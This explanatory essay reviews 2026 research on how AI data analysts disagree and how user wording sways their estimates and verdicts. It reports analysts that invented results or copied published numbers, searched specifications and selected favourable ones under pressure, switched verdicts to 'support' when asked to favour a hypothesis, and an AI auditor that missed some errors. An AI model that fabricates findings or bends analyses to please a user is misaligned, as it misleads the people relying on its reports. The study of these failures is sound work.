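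The reported link between analysts' ideology and their results may not be real. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the published numbers but traced the link to an error in coding one variable, which had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results ran against the ideology hypothesis. After they restored those points, the association was no longer statistically significant. A result that depends on four teams out of 71 is too fragile to rely on, though losing significance does not prove that beliefs have no influence. For now, these studies do not establish that analysts' politics drove their results, and the wide disagreement among teams needs some other explanation.

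### How much of the spread came from a vague question?

The main objection to the red-card study is that the teams were not all answering the same question. Two sociologists read the teams' reports and identified at least four interpretations of the question. Each corresponds to a possible interpretation of the manager's question about the webinar.

| Reading | Red cards | Webinar |
|---|---|---|
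| Describe a difference | Do darker-skinned players get more red cards? | Did attenders cancel less often? |
| Isolate an effect | Do referees treat otherwise similar players differently because of skin tone? | Did attending make customers less likely to cancel? |
| Find predictors | What best predicts a red card, and is skin tone part of it? | What best predicts a cancellation, and is attendance part of it? |
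| Explore | Does an unorthodox method turn up anything new? | Is there anything interesting in the customer list? |

Each reading requires different controls. Describing a difference requires none beyond the number of games. A predictive model can include any variable that improves the fit, even one that would bias an estimate of an effect. For example, six teams controlled for the number of goals a player had scored. But a player who gets a red card leaves the pitch and misses at least the next match, so he has less time to score. Goals are therefore partly a result of red cards, and controlling for goals can distort the comparison.

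To see how much a clear question would help, the sociologists chose the second reading and ran 486 versions of the analysis, varying the controls and how they were measured. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the teams' 1.31. The estimates varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.06 compared with 0.45 among the 29 teams.

That comparison overstates the difference, because two imprecise estimates, 2.88 and 2.93, account for much of the 0.45. Without them, the figure is about 0.18 even before anyone clarifies the question. Among ten teams that had clearly been trying to isolate an effect, it was 0.10, so a clear question does seem to narrow the estimates considerably. It changed the verdicts much less. Of the 486 models, 68% gave statistically significant results, compared with 69% of the teams.

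The 486 models also came from one pair of researchers, who prepared the data in one way and used one type of statistical model. They acknowledge that this leaves out coding errors and differences in data preparation. Breznau and colleagues likewise say that simulated specifications in general start from one team's approach and may miss much of what separate teams would do.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, raises a similar objection to the immigration study. The study had at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support, on topics such as pensions, housing and jobs, so he thinks it tested several hypotheses rather than one. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agree that careful specification matters, but say they set out to copy a situation social scientists often face, in which someone has a hypothesis and some data that seem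 suitable for testing it. There is also evidence that Engzell's point does not fully explain the spread. The organisers recorded which survey question and immigration measure each model used, and these choices, together with all the other recorded design choices, explained very little of the spread.

The finance study offers the best test of this objection, because its six questions differed in how much interpretation they required. "Market efficiency" has to be defined before anyone can measure it, while the share of trading done for clients needs much less interpretation because every trade record said whether it was for a client. Estimates varied less for the questions that needed less interpretation, as the objection predicts, but the teams' methods still led to detectably different answers on all six.

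The easiest thing for the manager to fix is therefore the wording of the question. "Did the webinar reduce cancellations?" leaves the AI analyst to choose among the readings in the table, and a fluent answer to the first reading can easily be mistaken for an answer to the second. A better question would be "Among the customers who attended, how many more would have cancelled within 90 days of the webinar if they had not attended?" This specifies the group, the outcome, the period and the comparison, which together define the estimand. The analyst would still have to choose how to clean the data, which controls to include and which statistical model to use, so two careful analysts could answer even this question differently. They could also agree and both be wrong if the customer list lacks important information.

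## How far AI analysts disagree on the same question

Many-analysts studies are expensive to run with people. Gao and Xiao (2026) report in *When AI Analysts Disagree* that the finance study took about 27 person-years of work. They ran a similar study with AI analysts in about 25 hours for $1,558. Anyone can run a small version by asking the same question again in a new chat. The AI analysts' answers varied widely in some experiments, while in others they agreed more closely than human teams did, but on different values from the human teams.

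### Nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets

The largest of these experiments, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), gave AI analysts three datasets, each with a hypothesis and a fixed estimand.

| Data | Question | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| The red-card data | Do dark-skinned players get more red cards? | Adjusted difference in the probability of a red card |
| A randomised trial of AI coding tools | Do the tools make programmers slower? | Ratio of typical completion times with and without AI |
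| US election surveys | Do people who watch more TV news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology? | Standardised regression coefficient |

The AI analysts ran on four models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and two open-weight models, Qwen3 235B and Qwen3 Coder 480B. Each analyst worked alone for up to an hour and chose how to clean the data, which controls to include and which statistical model to fit. It then reported whether the data supported the hypothesis. Inconclusive results counted as "not supported".

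The instructions for each run also assigned the AI one of five personas. One was neutral, one suspected that the hypothesis was false, and one was already convinced that it was true. A fourth, confirmation-seeking persona had to search exhaustively for the most favourable result it could defend. The most extreme persona was told to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis, and its instructions added "I DONT CARE HOW".

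The analysts disagreed on all three datasets. On the election surveys, even the runs that passed a quality check produced estimates ranging from negative to positive. The analysts used different numbers of controls, types of regression and standard error calculations, and combined the election years differently. On the coding trial, they differed in how they handled recorded times of zero and how they accounted for differences between programmers. All the analysts had the same estimand, so a vague question cannot fully explain the disagreement.

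On the election surveys, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher with the most extreme persona than with the sceptical one. On the coding trial, the gap was 66 points. Few users would give instructions like the extreme persona's, so these gaps show how far someone could push the result, not how much two ordinary users would disagree. Results differed only modestly between the sceptical and convinced personas.

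### What the AI auditor caught

A separate AI auditor, also running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of every run, including the code and its output. It passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs (67%). The table shows how many it rejected.

| Model | Neutral persona | Most extreme persona | All five personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 48% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 32% | 28% |
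| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 57% | 26% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 84% | 48% |

Bertran and his co-authors added the auditor because some analysts in early trials invented results, and others repeated published findings from memory instead of analysing the data. The auditor also rejected runs that estimated the wrong quantity or left out measures of uncertainty. Specification search and overstated conclusions were much more common among the runs it rejected. Sonnet's low rejection rate may partly reflect a model's bias towards work like its own, although the auditor rejected nearly half of Sonnet's runs under the most extreme persona.

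Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas, but the remaining runs still disagreed. An auditor that judges each run separately can pass two defensible analyses that give different answers. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) adds that a single verdict on a whole run does not show which of the run's choices are unsound.

The auditor also did not reliably notice when an analyst's conclusion contradicted its own estimate. In fewer than 1% of analyses, the analyst reported "supported" when the estimate pointed against the hypothesis, or the reverse. Bertran and colleagues corrected these cases with a rule that compared the sign of the estimate with the hypothesis. A non-expert can make the same comparison by eye.

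More detailed instructions can reduce the spread. When the analysts received one human team's documented method from the red-card study and permission to depart from it, their estimates clustered around that team's result.

### The same prompt, run again

Personas and a mix of models add variation that a user repeating one prompt would not see. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, measured the variation that remains by running each of 48 configurations ten times, for 480 attempts in all. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini Flash 3 and Gemini Pro 3. For most models they also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely next word.

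The task was one a manager might give a junior analyst. The models had to combine twelve years of government appointment records from New Brunswick, identify reappointments, and test whether departments that made more appointments had higher reappointment rates, which is a question about association rather than cause.

Results sometimes differed between runs with identical settings, even at a temperature of zero. The estimates formed clusters, which Cui and Alexander trace mainly to data preparation. Some models left out files or read the years differently. The code could also differ in which record it treated as someone's first appointment when records tied in the sorting order, and in whether it kept records with no department. A user who reads only the final regression result would not see these differences in data preparation.

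The conclusions varied less than the estimates. Most runs found no significant relationship, as a human analyst had. The exceptions were a few runs in which the model wrote the whole analysis from one prompt. The models wrote their code without seeing intermediate results, so an AI analyst that can inspect its output might be more consistent, or it might face more choices that lead runs to diverge.

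Many of the models' reappointment rates matched the human analyst's, but those that didn't were nearly always lower, so averaging the runs would not remove the difference.

### When AI analysts agree with one another

In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) repeated the finance study with 158 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and compared the results with those of the 164 human teams. The table shows estimated yearly changes in per cent. The "spread" is the width of the middle half of the estimates, the measure used for nonstandard errors.

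| Market feature | AI median | Human median | AI spread | Human spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.2 | −1.1 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Realised spread (a trading cost) | −0.2 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| Clients' share of trading | −3.7 | −3.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Clients' realised spread | −0.8 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 0.5 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 21.4 |

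Huang and colleagues conclude that AI estimates generally vary less, but on this measure the AI spread was smaller for three features, equal for one and larger for two. The conclusion holds better for extreme answers, because the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile was narrower for the AI on every feature except clients' use of market orders.

That exception may come from how the code handled missing data. The data provider did not allow the trade records to go to a language model, so GPT-5.2 wrote its code from a description and ten sample rows. The field identifying market orders was available only from November 2009, and code that treated earlier blanks as "not a market order" would have shown a huge increase that never happened.

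To see which choices set the AI apart, Huang and his co-authors matched each human and AI analysis to the closest combination of choices from a common menu, then compared the estimates those combinations produce. After this matching, the median estimate for market efficiency was a rise of 3.5% a year for the AI and a fall of 4.8% for the human teams. The biggest source of the difference was how they calculated yearly change. All 158 AI runs fitted a straight-line trend, but only 36% of human teams did, while 58% averaged the relative changes from one period to the next.

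These methods can give different results even on three numbers. If a measure goes from 100 to 150 and back to 100 over three years, the straight-line trend is zero, but the relative changes of +50% and −33% average about +8% a year.

The AI runs also all left outliers unchanged when measuring market efficiency, while 34% of human teams removed or capped them. GPT-5.2 could not look at the data, which may partly explain this. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 made similar choices.

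"Error" here means a departure from what human researchers do, and the humans are not always right. Some human teams averaged daily relative changes and scaled them up to a year, which biases the result strongly downwards. Almost no AI run did this. But the eight best human teams, judged by their credentials, code and peer ratings, had medians close to those of the full human group, so weak human work doesn't seem to explain the gap.

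### Why both patterns can hold

Part of the conflict comes from comparing AI estimates with human ones. The GPT-5.2 estimates of market efficiency were less spread out than the human estimates, but the middle half still ranged from −2.7% to +1.6% a year, so two runs could easily have differed on whether markets had become more or less efficient.

The experiments also differed in which choices they left to the analysts, and Gao and Xiao show how much this matters. They gave 150 AI analysts, 100 running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6, ten years of trading data for a large US share fund and asked, among other questions, whether trading volume had changed. Analysts who measured volume in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those who counted shares found a fall of 4.6% a year. Both can be true if the share price rose. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variation,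 and analysts who chose the same measure differed by at most 0.25 percentage points. Specifying "number of shares" in the question would have removed almost all the disagreement. On the question about market efficiency, no single choice explained more than 17% of the variation, so specifying one would have reduced disagreement much less.

The analysts' choice of measure also depends on the model they run on. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet analysts chose one family of measures, while every Opus analyst chose another. When Gao and Xiao gave the task to 35 analysts running on two of OpenAI's Codex models, 34 counted shares. A user who kept rerunning Codex would have seen nearly every analyst use the same measure, and might never have learned that measuring in dollars reverses the answer.

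AI analysts sometimes try as many specifications as people do, or more. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration question to Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) 20 times each. Codex averaged 18 specifications per run and Claude Code averaged 53, compared with 16 for a sample of human teams. The estimates were mostly similar to the human ones, and only two Claude Code runs and three Codex runs supported the hypothesis. But Claude Code's main model usually included both the level of immigration and its rate of change, which none of the 342 human models in the sample did. An AI analyst can therefore try many specifications and still make the same choice in most of them.

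A simple equation separates the two problems. Suppose that run r of an AI analyst gives the estimate

X_r = θ + b + d_r

where θ is the correct answer, b is an error shared by every run, and d_r is whatever is particular to that run and averages out to zero. Subtracting one run from another gives d_1 − d_2, and b disappears. Rerunning therefore reveals the spread but says nothing about the shared error. The average of many runs approaches θ + b, so it is no closer to the truth than b allows.

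In the webinar example, suppose account size is a mediator and the webinar prevented 10 cancellations per 100 customers. If seven of ten runs adjust for size and three do not, the manager will get seven estimates of zero and three of 10, and will know that the disagreement needs explaining. If all ten runs adjust for size, every estimate will be zero, and the manager may feel more confident in a wrong answer.

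### Different checks for spread and shared error

A user can check whether an AI analyst's answers vary by asking it the same question several times, each time in a new chat that cannot draw on earlier answers. Two or three runs are often too few. If 30% of runs would reach the opposite verdict from the rest, three runs will still all agree 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), while ten runs will all agree only about 3% of the time.

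Comparing analyses reveals a shared error only if at least one of them doesn't contain it. Adding a model from another company may help, as it would have with trading volume, but models from different companies can default to the same method. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's Claude analysts fitted a trend line, as the GPT-5.2 runs did. The Claude analysts had access to the data, so GPT-5.2's lack of access cannot be the only reason. Gao and Xiao suggest that the wording of the task, which asked for an average yearly change, may have encouraged trend lines. But most of the human finance teams, who had the same instructions as GPT-5.2, used a different method.

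Asking one AI to review another's work does not reliably settle disagreements between AI analysts. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, written AI reviews led 42% of the analysts to change their measure but left the spread of their estimates almost unchanged. After the analysts then saw the five top-rated reports, 87% of those measuring trading volume in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those measuring it in shares switched to dollars. In other cases the estimates did converge, mainly because analysts copied the reports.

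### Tests on late-2026 models

Both problems persist in newer models. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested models on biological data and found that repeated runs on unchanged data agreed only 47% of the time for Claude models and 50% for GPT-5.6-Sol. GPT-5.6-Sol's estimates of how strongly natural selection favoured a gene variant ranged from 0.04 to 0.10 on the same data.

Agreement was higher on a forecasting task in November 2026. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, asked AI analysts whether they could predict investment returns better than a simple average. On simulated data with nothing to predict, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion in all three runs in 80% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 85% and GPT-6.1 Terra in 70%.

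The clearest recent examples of errors that rerunning the code does not reveal come from brain research. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to judge 36 claims about Alzheimer's disease as supported, contradicted or undetermined, using data on 5,029 people. Each model made three independent runs. The code from every run reproduced the numbers reported in that run, but each model disagreed with the experts' answer in 29 of 108 judgements (27%).

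One claim was that people with two proteins linked to Alzheimer's, amyloid and tau, were more likely to develop dementia. Both models found that 6 of 36 people with the proteins had developed it, compared with 2 of more than 340 without them. The experts considered the claim supported because it held under all 16 specifications they tried and in 98% of random resamples of the participants. Opus agreed in all three runs, while Astra answered "undetermined" in all three, citing the small number of cases. For another claim, the association appeared in only 68% of resamples, so the experts called the claim undetermined. Astra gave the same answer in all three runs, while Opus answered "supported" each time.

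Someone who used only one of these models would have seen three matching answers on each claim, and all three answers would have been wrong for one of the two claims. Asking both models would have shown that they disagreed, but not which answer was right. Checking the arithmetic would not have resolved the disagreement either, because the models differed over how much evidence a conclusion needs.

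## How the user's wording moves the search and the verdict

Repeating a question shows how much an AI analyst's answers vary when the wording stays the same. But the manager could ask about the webinar in many ways, such as "Did the webinar reduce cancellations?", "I think the webinar reduced cancellations. Can you check?" or "I need to show that the webinar reduced cancellations." The data and the effect are the same in all three, so the estimate should not change.

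Language models tend to give answers that match what a user believes or seems to want, even when those answers are less accurate, which researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier tests on medical and mathematical questions, in which models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. Sycophancy is harder to spot in a data analysis, where several answers may be defensible. The user's wording can affect which specifications the AI analyst tries, which one it reports, and how it turns its estimates into a verdict.

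### How a stated belief affects a long search

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI analysts opposing beliefs and recorded every specification they tried, to see where a belief enters an analysis. The analysts studied whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. Each of the four questions had two personas, such as a scientist who favours immigration and one who opposes it. Twenty analysts, running on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, took each persona.

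Each analyst ran ten rounds of ten specifications, looking at the results between rounds, and then had to choose one of the 100 to report. Every persona included an instruction to analyse the data rigorously and no request for a particular result.

In the first round, analysts with opposing beliefs got nearly identical average results on all four questions. The gap between them widened over the rounds, and widened again when they chose what to report. Miao and colleagues attribute the first increase to exploration and the second to selection. The table applies this to the webinar, using invented estimates of how many percentage points the webinar took off the cancellation rate.

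| | Average in round 1 | Average in round 10 | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst told the webinar probably worked | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Analyst told it probably did not | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gap | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Here exploration and selection each add 3 points to the gap. In the real experiment, both contributed substantially on all four questions.

The analysts' notes show how exploration can drift when one analyst questions a result that another accepts. Two analysts ran simple regressions and got similar small negative estimates of immigration's effect on support for welfare. The anti-immigration analyst took them as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration analyst suspected that differences between countries had distorted them, and planned to control for country. That worry is reasonable, and a careful analyst might have raised it whatever the estimates were.

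Pro-immigration analysts were also more likely than anti-immigration analysts to measure immigration by the flow of new migrants, which tended to give positive estimates, and less likely to use the share of residents born abroad, which tended to give negative ones. Either measure is easy to justify in a report.

On the immigration question, the average estimates reported by the two sides differed by 2.0 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share. The gap between human teams with opposing views was 2.8 points, so the AI analysts reproduced 72% of it. (These figures leave out analyses that failed an AI review for major errors.)

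The gap between the human teams is an unreliable benchmark. It comes from the data that Borjas and Breznau used to claim ideological bias, a finding that Auspurg and Brüderl traced to a coding error. Miao and colleagues also classed human teams as anti-immigration if they believed that immigration reduces support for welfare, but someone can believe that and still favour immigration. Neither problem affects the gap between the AI analysts.

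The AI analysts' results also looked much more certain than the human teams'. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction are statistically significant. The average z-statistics of the two AI groups differed by 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the human groups.

Miao and colleagues also made null data by shuffling the immigration figures among countries and years, which broke any link with attitudes to welfare. The two sides still reported opposing results, 0.8 points apart on average. They also disagreed when the experiment used Codex with GPT-5.4, and when every analyst had to estimate the same quantity. So the manager can fix that quantity by wording the question carefully, but this does not remove the influence of a stated belief.

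### The same estimates with a different verdict

Wording can also change the verdict while barely changing the estimates. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex rarely concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy. In a second set of runs, the instructions asked them to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to that hypothesis.

| | Claude Code, ordinary request | Claude Code, asked to favour the hypothesis | Codex, ordinary request | Codex, asked to favour the hypothesis |
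|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates significantly in the predicted direction | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that concluded "support" | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The share of Claude Code's verdicts that supported the claim rose from 10% to 90%, although about three-quarters of its estimates still did not show the predicted effect. Someone who compared only the estimates would have thought the request made little difference. Codex's verdicts and estimates both changed little.

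Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code's behaviour mainly to plans that lacked a rule for reaching a verdict. Under the ordinary request, 11 of its 20 plans stated such a rule, such as counting the hypothesis as supported if at least four of six estimates were negative and significant. When the request favoured the hypothesis, only eight of 20 plans stated one, and at least ten of the other 12 runs concluded "support".

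But plans without rules can explain only part of the change. Eighteen runs concluded "support", and at least six of them must have had a rule, since only eight runs did. Under the ordinary request, none of the 11 runs with a rule concluded "support". The change was bigger at the end of the analysis, where the number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from ten to two, because Claude Code often wrote a rule and then reached its verdict without citing it.

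Without a rule, an AI analyst can choose its verdict after seeing the results, but it does not always choose one that favours the hypothesis. None of Codex's plans under the ordinary request had a section setting out a rule, yet only three of those 20 runs concluded "support".

### Why the verdict rule matters

Suppose an AI analyst tests six outcomes at the 5% significance level, the tests are independent, and the webinar affected none of the outcomes. If the rule is "supported if any one result is significant", the chance of a false "supported" is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26.5%. If at least four results must be significant, the chance is under 0.01%. There are 15 ways to pick four tests out of six, so the chance of exactly four false positives is 15 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95², or about 0.008%, and five or six are even less likely.

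A strict rule also misses more real effects. The last column below assumes that the webinar affected all six outcomes and that each test had a 50% chance of detecting the effect.

| Rule for six independent tests | "Supported" when there is no effect | "Supported" when there is an effect |
|---|---|---|
| At least one significant | 26.5% | 98.4% |
| At least two significant | 3.3% | 89.1% |
| At least four significant | Under 0.01% | 34.4% |

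The right row depends on the decision. A manager deciding whether to send a free reminder email can tolerate more false alarms than one deciding whether to hire a webinar team. But whoever chooses the rule has to do so before seeing the results. If two of six tests are significant, an analyst can report "supported" under the first rule or "not supported" under the last, and describe the tests accurately in either case. Someone who picks the rule afterwards to get a "yes" is in effect using the loosest one.

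Real outcomes are usually correlated, which brings the rules' false-positive rates closer together. If all six outcomes always rose and fell together, every rule in the table would give a false "supported" 5% of the time. Correlation matters even more for rules that count only the direction of the estimates. One Claude Code run concluded "support" because 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the predicted direction. If there were no effect and the estimates were independent, the chance of 16 or more pointing that way would be less than 0.1%. But the estimates came from the same surveys, and if they all moved together, the chance would be 50%.

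Even a rule chosen in advance can make a small difference in evidence look large. In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) tested how the versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude available at the time interpret p-values. One question gave the average survival of two groups of patients, 8.2 and 7.5 months, and asked how the groups compared. The p-value has no bearing on which average is larger. Yet on such questions, the models tended to change their answers when the p-value crossed 0.05 or 0.10, and reminding them not to rely on thresholds didn't help. A p-value of 0.049 is almost the same evidence as one of 0.051, so the manager should ask for the estimate and its interval as well as the verdict.

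### Asking for a harsher or kinder reading

The user's wording can also influence the verdict after the analysis is finished, when they ask what the results mean. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a language model four fixed summaries of results, each with four different requests, and collected 30 reports for every combination. The table shows how often another AI judged that the report's conclusion differed from the correct one.

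| Results in the summary | Neutral request | Request for complete honesty | Request for harsh criticism | Request to look for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| A difference explained by a confounder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, with plenty of data | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| No clear effect, with too little data | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

In this test, asking an AI analyst to be brutal led it to doubt a real effect almost every time, so a manager can't rely on that request as a safe way to check a result. The model treated the sample size, or the similarity of the effects across tasks, as a reason for distrust, though it did not invent numbers. Harsh wording also made the tone more negative in 83–100% of reports, even when the conclusion was right.

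Most of the reports behind the 100% in the bottom row said that the data showed there was no effect, when there was too little data to tell. Asking for significance encouraged the model to claim a positive effect, but it mostly made the model overconfident that there was none.

The confounder row is only partly reassuring. The model stuck to the correct finding under every wording, but the summary had already shown that the difference disappeared when another variable was controlled for. Nothing in the manager's customer list indicates that account size needs to be controlled for.

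### "Determine" and "I want to show"

It's hard to tell whether a user's wording made an answer worse without knowing the right answer, so Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, simulated five years of price data from 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged with others. They built in price rises of 7–10% in three departments and none in three others. The rises were gradual, and by the end the average across all departments was about 4.2%. A sound but simple analysis that averaged over the whole period after the mergers would find about 2%.

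They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. In one prompt, the user wanted to "determine" whether hospitals raise prices after merging. In the other two, the user wrote "I want to show" that they do, or that they do not. Most models answered each prompt 30 times, and the Gemini models 15 times.

The prompts generally moved the most accurate models' estimates in the direction the user wanted. The request to show no rise pulled the estimates from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 especially strongly towards zero. The results were similar when Allen and Peterson relabelled the hospitals as shops and the prices as revenue.

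To compare models, they measured what share of the neutral estimate disappeared under the negative prompt:

(neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) ÷ neutral estimate

If a model estimates a 2% rise when asked to determine the effect and a 0.5% rise when asked to show that there was no effect, the share is 0.75. Models that were more accurate under the neutral prompt often had higher shares. Allen and Peterson suggest that a capable model can generate more ways to do an analysis and is also better at inferring what the user wants.

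This isn't a reason for the manager to choose a weaker model, because a model that makes the same crude comparison every time will score well for stability even if its answer is always wrong. The measure also mixes estimates with verdicts, because Allen and Peterson counted a conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. If a model calculated a 1.8% rise but concluded that there was no effect, its estimate would be recorded as zero. Some of the apparent movement in the estimates may therefore have been movement in the verdicts, as with Claude Code.

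Allen and Peterson think that the size of an effect, its significance and the methods should not depend on what the user wants. One could object that a user who says "I want to show" is asking for that result, so the models were only being helpful. Allen and Peterson reply that a calculator is broken if it gives a different sum because the user hopes for one. They accept that a helpful analyst might present the findings kindly or suggest other analyses.

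I find the reply more convincing for a report that other people will read. 

A colleague who receives only the result cannot tell that the manager asked for a particular conclusion. An AI analyst that follows such a request could at least say in the report that it selected the results to support that conclusion.

A user can also reveal the expected answer without asking for it, for instance by attaching last year's report. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code (running Opus 4.6) and Codex (running GPT-5.3-Codex) to reproduce published results. Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and both agents recognised this every time. When the folder also contained the published paper, Claude Code recognised it 63.3% of the time and Codex 90.0%. In the other cases they tended to copy the expected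 number from the paper.

### Why the studies disagree about stated beliefs

Miao and colleagues found that a stated belief alone moved the estimates, but Alizadeh and colleagues did not. In a third set of runs, Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code and Codex that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimate hardly changed for either agent. The number of runs with a verdict of "support" rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, which could easily be chance.

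The two studies' results most likely differ because of when the analysts saw their results. Alizadeh and colleagues had the analysts write a plan before running anything and then carry it out, while Miao and colleagues let them revise their approach after each of ten rounds. In the first round, before the analysts had seen any results, Miao and colleagues also found almost no gap. This explanation also fits the earlier finding that models produced fewer false positives when they had to commit to each analysis before seeing its data.

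The personas also differed in strength. Miao and colleagues described a scientist who approaches analysis from their own perspective and trusts their own judgement about which findings matter, and they reminded the analysts of that perspective in every round's instructions. Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief once, at the start.

The two studies also measured different things. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, which should produce a larger gap than comparing one belief with none. They looked at the single result each analyst chose from 100, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run, which can hide selection. If an analyst gets 99 estimates of zero and one of 5, and reports the 5, the average is only 0.05.

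This explanation is provisional because nobody has yet changed these features one at a time, and the models differed too. Other evidence suggests that the exact request matters. Bertran and colleagues found only modest differences between sceptical and convinced personas. According to Balani and Panda, Asher and colleagues (2026) found that two coding agents resisted some kinds of pressure for significant results but not others.

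A manager's opinion may therefore pose less risk in the first message of a chat than in the tenth. Saying "I think the webinar worked" might have little effect if the AI analyst commits to a plan and runs it once. It could matter more in a long conversation, where the analyst sees each result before deciding what to try next.

### Asking newer models for a finding

A request can encourage an AI analyst to search for a result even when the user states no belief. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (November 2026) gave AI analysts simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time, far above the nominal 5%.

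The analysts sometimes tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem because their choice of tests had depended on the data.

Gunsilius and colleagues measure the problem by rerunning the AI analyst on many random subsets of the data. They compare how often it chooses the same analysis overall with how often it does so when that analysis looks favourable:

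λ = P(chosen | favourable result) ÷ P(chosen)

If the choice to report a test doesn't depend on the results, λ is 1. When there is no effect, a valid test is significant 5% of the time overall but, by Bayes' rule, λ × 5% of the time when the analyst chooses to report it, so a larger λ means more false positives among reported tests.

On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose an analysis when its result was significant. At that ratio, a nominal false-positive rate of 5% becomes about 12%. An AI analyst's account of how carefully it searched is therefore weak evidence of what it did. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to choose an analysis when its result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same specification every time.

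The method assumes that the user's request stays the same, so it does not cover a manager who changes the question after seeing each answer.

### Comparing different wordings

Allen and Peterson recommend asking the same question in neutral, confirming and opposing ways. The manager could ask an AI analyst, in separate chats, to determine whether the webinar reduced cancellations, to show that it did, and to show that it did not. The estimates and the verdicts are worth comparing separately, since Claude Code's verdicts changed while its estimates barely moved.

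Each wording needs to be tested in several chats. If three neutral chats give reductions of 1, 4 and 7 points, and a chat asked to "show" the effect gives a reduction of 6, that result is within the neutral range and is no sign that the wording mattered.

The manager can also state the verdict rule in the first message, such as calling the webinar effective only if the whole 95% interval for the reduction in cancellations is above 2 percentage points. The raw 10-point gap passes this test and the size-adjusted estimate of zero fails it. The rule stops the AI analyst from choosing a verdict to suit the manager, but it cannot determine which estimate is the right one.

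## What the report leaves out and what readers notice

A verdict rule controls how the AI analyst interprets its estimate, but the manager still depends on the report to learn where the estimate came from. Reports leave out many of the choices made in the code, and experiments with experts and business users suggest that readers often miss errors and omissions.

### Choices that appear only in the code

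A silent decision is an analytic choice that appears in the code but not in the written report. *ForkSCOPE* describes a system that finds such decisions by comparing the code with the report. Its developers tried it on 223 analyses of the red-card data. AI analysts running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 204 of them for the study by Bertran and colleagues, and human teams from the original study produced the other 19.

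A language model first assigns every line of code either to a decision, such as dropping players who have no skin-tone rating, or to routine work, such as loading a file. It then divides the report into separate claims and links each decision to any claims that refer to it. A decision that no claim refers to is called silent. The system found 3,946 decisions, or about 18 per analysis. It doesn't need a list of choices drawn up in advance, and such lists have large gaps. Bertran and colleagues had compiled a list of eleven choices, and 60% of the most common decisions had no counterpart in it.

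The developers also measured how many of the decisions in the code could be recovered from the report alone.

| | AI reports | Human reports |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions recovered from the report | 64% | 53% |
| Recovered decisions that matched the code | 92% | 85% |

Multiplying the two rows suggests that a reader would get a correct account of about 59% of the decisions from an AI report and 45% from a human one. The comparison with people is uncertain because it is based on only 19 teams.

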